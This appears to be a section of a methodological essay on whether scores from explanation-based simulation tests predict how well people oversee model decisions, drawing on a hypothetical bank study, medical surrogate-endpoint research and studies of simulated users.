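The bank study could justify using simulation scores to choose overseers, but not to choose explanation methods. Justifying that second use would require a study in which each method is one data point, with an average simulation score and an average oversight score.

If the two averages are unrelated, all 24 possible orders of four methods are equally likely, so the ranking by simulation score has an 8.3% chance (2 in 24) of perfectly matching or perfectly reversing the ranking by oversight. Even perfect agreement is therefore not significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. With five methods, the chance drops to 1.7% (2 in 120). Real agreement will rarely be perfect, however, and by the same formula as before, researchers need about 10 methods to detect a true correlation of .8 across methods and about 20 to detect one of .6.

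These numbers are correct only if the averages are measured without error. Suppose the methods' true averages have a standard deviation of 5 points on both measures, while individuals' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points in simulation and 20 in oversight. If each average comes from 50 people, a true correlation of .8 shrinks to an observed correlation of about .64, and the number of methods needed rises from 10 to 17.

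If the same 50 people supply both averages for a method, the study would take only 850 people, but an unusually able group would raise both averages. The two measures would then seem to agree for a reason unrelated to the explanations. Researchers can avoid this by using separate groups for the two measures, which takes 1,700 people, or by estimating the link between the measures within groups and subtracting its effect. The 17 methods should also differ in more than details such as a SHAP chart's colours, because near-copies provide little new information.

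### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades with surrogate endpoints. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as a heart attack, because it is quicker or easier to obtain. A simulation score stands in for oversight in the same way.

*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a set of reporting guidelines, calls for individual-level evidence that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and trial-level evidence that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. The guidelines contrast two trial protocols. One relied on a correlation between arterial stiffness and heart disease, which is only individual-level evidence. The other cited a meta-analysis of randomized trials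 in which treatments' effects on blood pressure correlated with their effects on heart disease and death.

According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which treatments to pay for give the most weight to trial-level evidence, then to individual-level evidence, and the least to biological plausibility. The case for simulation tests still rests mostly on the plausible idea that people who can predict a model are better placed to notice when it goes wrong. The bank study would supply individual-level evidence, and a comparison of many explanation methods would supply trial-level evidence.

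The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s shows why a plausible rationale needs testing. Doctors hoped to prevent sudden deaths after heart attacks by giving patients drugs that suppress extra heartbeats. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 1,498 patients with frequent extra beats, 755 got encainide or flecainide and 743 got a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial after an average of 10 months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die as those on the placebo. The drugs did suppress the extra beats, as *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes, and a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths.

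The drugs probably killed patients because they also slow the electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged tissue with a poor blood supply. An explanation could likewise improve officers' simulation scores but make them catch fewer errors, as the attribution charts did in the bank's hypothetical comparison with past cases.

Karakasis and colleagues also warn against generalizing too far from the trial. Nearly four in five patients had joined within 30 days of a heart attack, and many had weakened hearts, but doctors went on to avoid flecainide for heart conditions the trial had not covered. Similarly, if one explanation method improved prediction and harmed oversight in one experiment, that would be a good reason to test similar methods, but it wouldn't prove that simulation scores are misleading everywhere.

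A single trial can establish a link between a surrogate measure and an outcome among patients, but according to *Reading, Conducting, and Developing Systematic Review and Individual Patient Data Meta-Analyses*, only a meta-analysis of several trials can measure the link between a treatment's effects on the two. Researchers who study explanations could share this work. If each laboratory randomly assigned people to receive an explanation or none, measured both simulation and oversight, and published both effects, twenty ordinary studies could provide data that no single team has the resources to collect.

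### Simulated users as a first filter

Researchers also need a cheap way to decide which of the dozens of explanation methods to test on people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson et al., 2022) proposes SimEvals, in which a machine-learning model takes the participant's place. The researcher trains the model on examples that pair the information a participant would get with the right answer, then tests it on new ones. If the model can't do the task, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

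Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with online participants, 20 for each kind of explanation, on two tasks. The first was to say whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature rose, which is close to counterfactual simulation. The second was to say whether a model had learned from faulty data, in which the average age of 38 had replaced the real ages of some high earners. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can look at the curves directly.

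| Explanation | Prediction: simulated user | Prediction: people | Faulty data: simulated user | Faulty data: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

In both tasks, the simulated users picked out the explanations that helped people. Large differences between simulated users carried over to people, although people scored much lower. Chen and colleagues intend the method to narrow the options before a study with people, not to replace the study. They caution that small differences between simulated users may not carry over.

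The table also contains some of the most direct evidence on ranking explanation methods by simulation score. LIME was the best explanation for predicting a model's outputs and the worst of the three for discovering that a model's data were faulty. A researcher who had chosen an explanation using the prediction task would have given people LIME, and people with LIME found the fault no more often than they would have by guessing. However, the two tasks used different models, and finding faulty data isn't the same as catching wrong outputs.

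Simulated users can miss ways that explanations mislead people. People shown SHAP explanations made less accurate predictions than the 50% expected from guessing. It is natural to read a SHAP chart as meaning that raising a feature with a positive contribution will raise the output, but this is often false. The simulated user learned from its examples not to rely on this reading, and its accuracy stayed above 50%.

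Chen and colleagues also report that their simulated users reproduced Hase and Bansal's finding that LIME helps people predict a model's output on census data. This is weaker support than it seems, because the simulated users saw LIME's explanation of each item they had to predict, which can give away the answer. Hase and Bansal's participants did not see explanations of the items they had to predict.

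*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) builds some human limits into a similar method, XAIsim2real. The simulated user is a two-level decision tree that receives rounded numbers and, in one version, uses only the two most important features. The study compares properties of explanations, such as how accurately an explanation matches the model and how little it changes between similar cases, rather than specific explanation methods. Comparing properties could help a researcher understand why a method works.

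The simulations predicted 17 differences between kinds of explanation. Nofshin and colleagues then tested 156 people on invented medical cases about aliens, so that participants couldn't use prior knowledge. Seven of the 17 differences were significant in the predicted direction, and none was significant in the opposite direction. With a median of 10 people per condition, the study could reliably detect only very large differences, so it doesn't settle whether the other ten exist.

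Thirteen of the 17 held among the better-performing half of participants in each condition. That figure is too favourable, because dropping low scorers makes the remaining scores more alike and differences easier to detect. The researchers had also chosen many of the test items because the simulated user got them right with the best explanation and wrong with the others.

The best kind of explanation again depended on the task. Accurate explanations were best when people had to check whether a decision relied on a forbidden feature, which is a real part of oversight. For counterfactual simulation, explanations that stayed the same across similar cases did best in the simulations. Researchers screening explanations for oversight should therefore give the simulated user an oversight task, such as picking out wrong loan decisions.

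Language models are a flawed alternative, although they need no training for the task and can answer in plain words. They take shortcuts of their own in simulation tests, and they are unreliable substitutes for people elsewhere. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that language models' answers differed notably from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed a question's meaning. This was true even of a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o could not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 participants.

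Schröder and colleagues recommend checking language models against human answers for every new application, which removes most of the savings. A more modest use of the models is to look for badly worded questions. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read a language model's reasoning to check that it interprets a question as they intended before they put the question to people. At the bank, this might reveal that "What will the model decide?" can be read as "What should the model decide?", a misreading that would ruin a simulation test.

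### Cost, rare errors and replaced models

Researchers may object that validating simulation tests this way defeats their purpose, because they use the tests to avoid expensive studies of real decisions. If the first session of the bank study takes an hour and the second takes two, measuring the simple correlation needs about 760 hours of participants' time, and testing incremental validity needs about 2,700. At the $12 an hour that Nofshin and colleagues paid their online participants, the two would cost roughly $9,000 and $32,000. Loan officers would cost several times as much, and each would be away from their work at the bank for three hours.

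The cost is reasonable if many laboratories later use the test. Researchers could first run the large study with ordinary people on a subject they know, such as food, and then check the result with a smaller group of officers. Tests with modest correlations can also save a lot of money. Draheim and colleagues cite an internal analysis that estimated the Navy's selection tests saved it more than $42 million in 2013 by reducing the number of trainees who dropped out.

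A quarter of the decisions in step 5 are wrong, far more than at a well-run bank, so the study could mislead if the people best at finding frequent errors aren't the best at staying alert for rare ones. To check this, the researchers could give some officers a long series of decisions with only a few errors. Individual scores would be very noisy, but the researchers could pool them to see whether high scorers on the simulation test still catch more of the errors.

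The bank's ordinary records could provide even more data. If 200 officers each reviewed 2,000 decisions a year and 1% were wrong, the records would contain 4,000 errors. Abulela and colleagues used hospital records in this way to study an outcome that affected fewer than 3 patients in 100. But the bank may not know for years which of its loan decisions were wrong.

The bank may also replace its model before the study ends. The officers could still finish the study using the old model's saved outputs, but the results may apply only to a model that is no longer in use. To address this, researchers could repeat the study with several models that differ in design and in the errors they make. If simulation scores predicted oversight about equally well for all of them, the bank would have some reason to expect the same of its next model. If the correlation were .30 for one model and zero for another,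 the bank would have to validate the test again after every replacement, or find out why the correlations differed.
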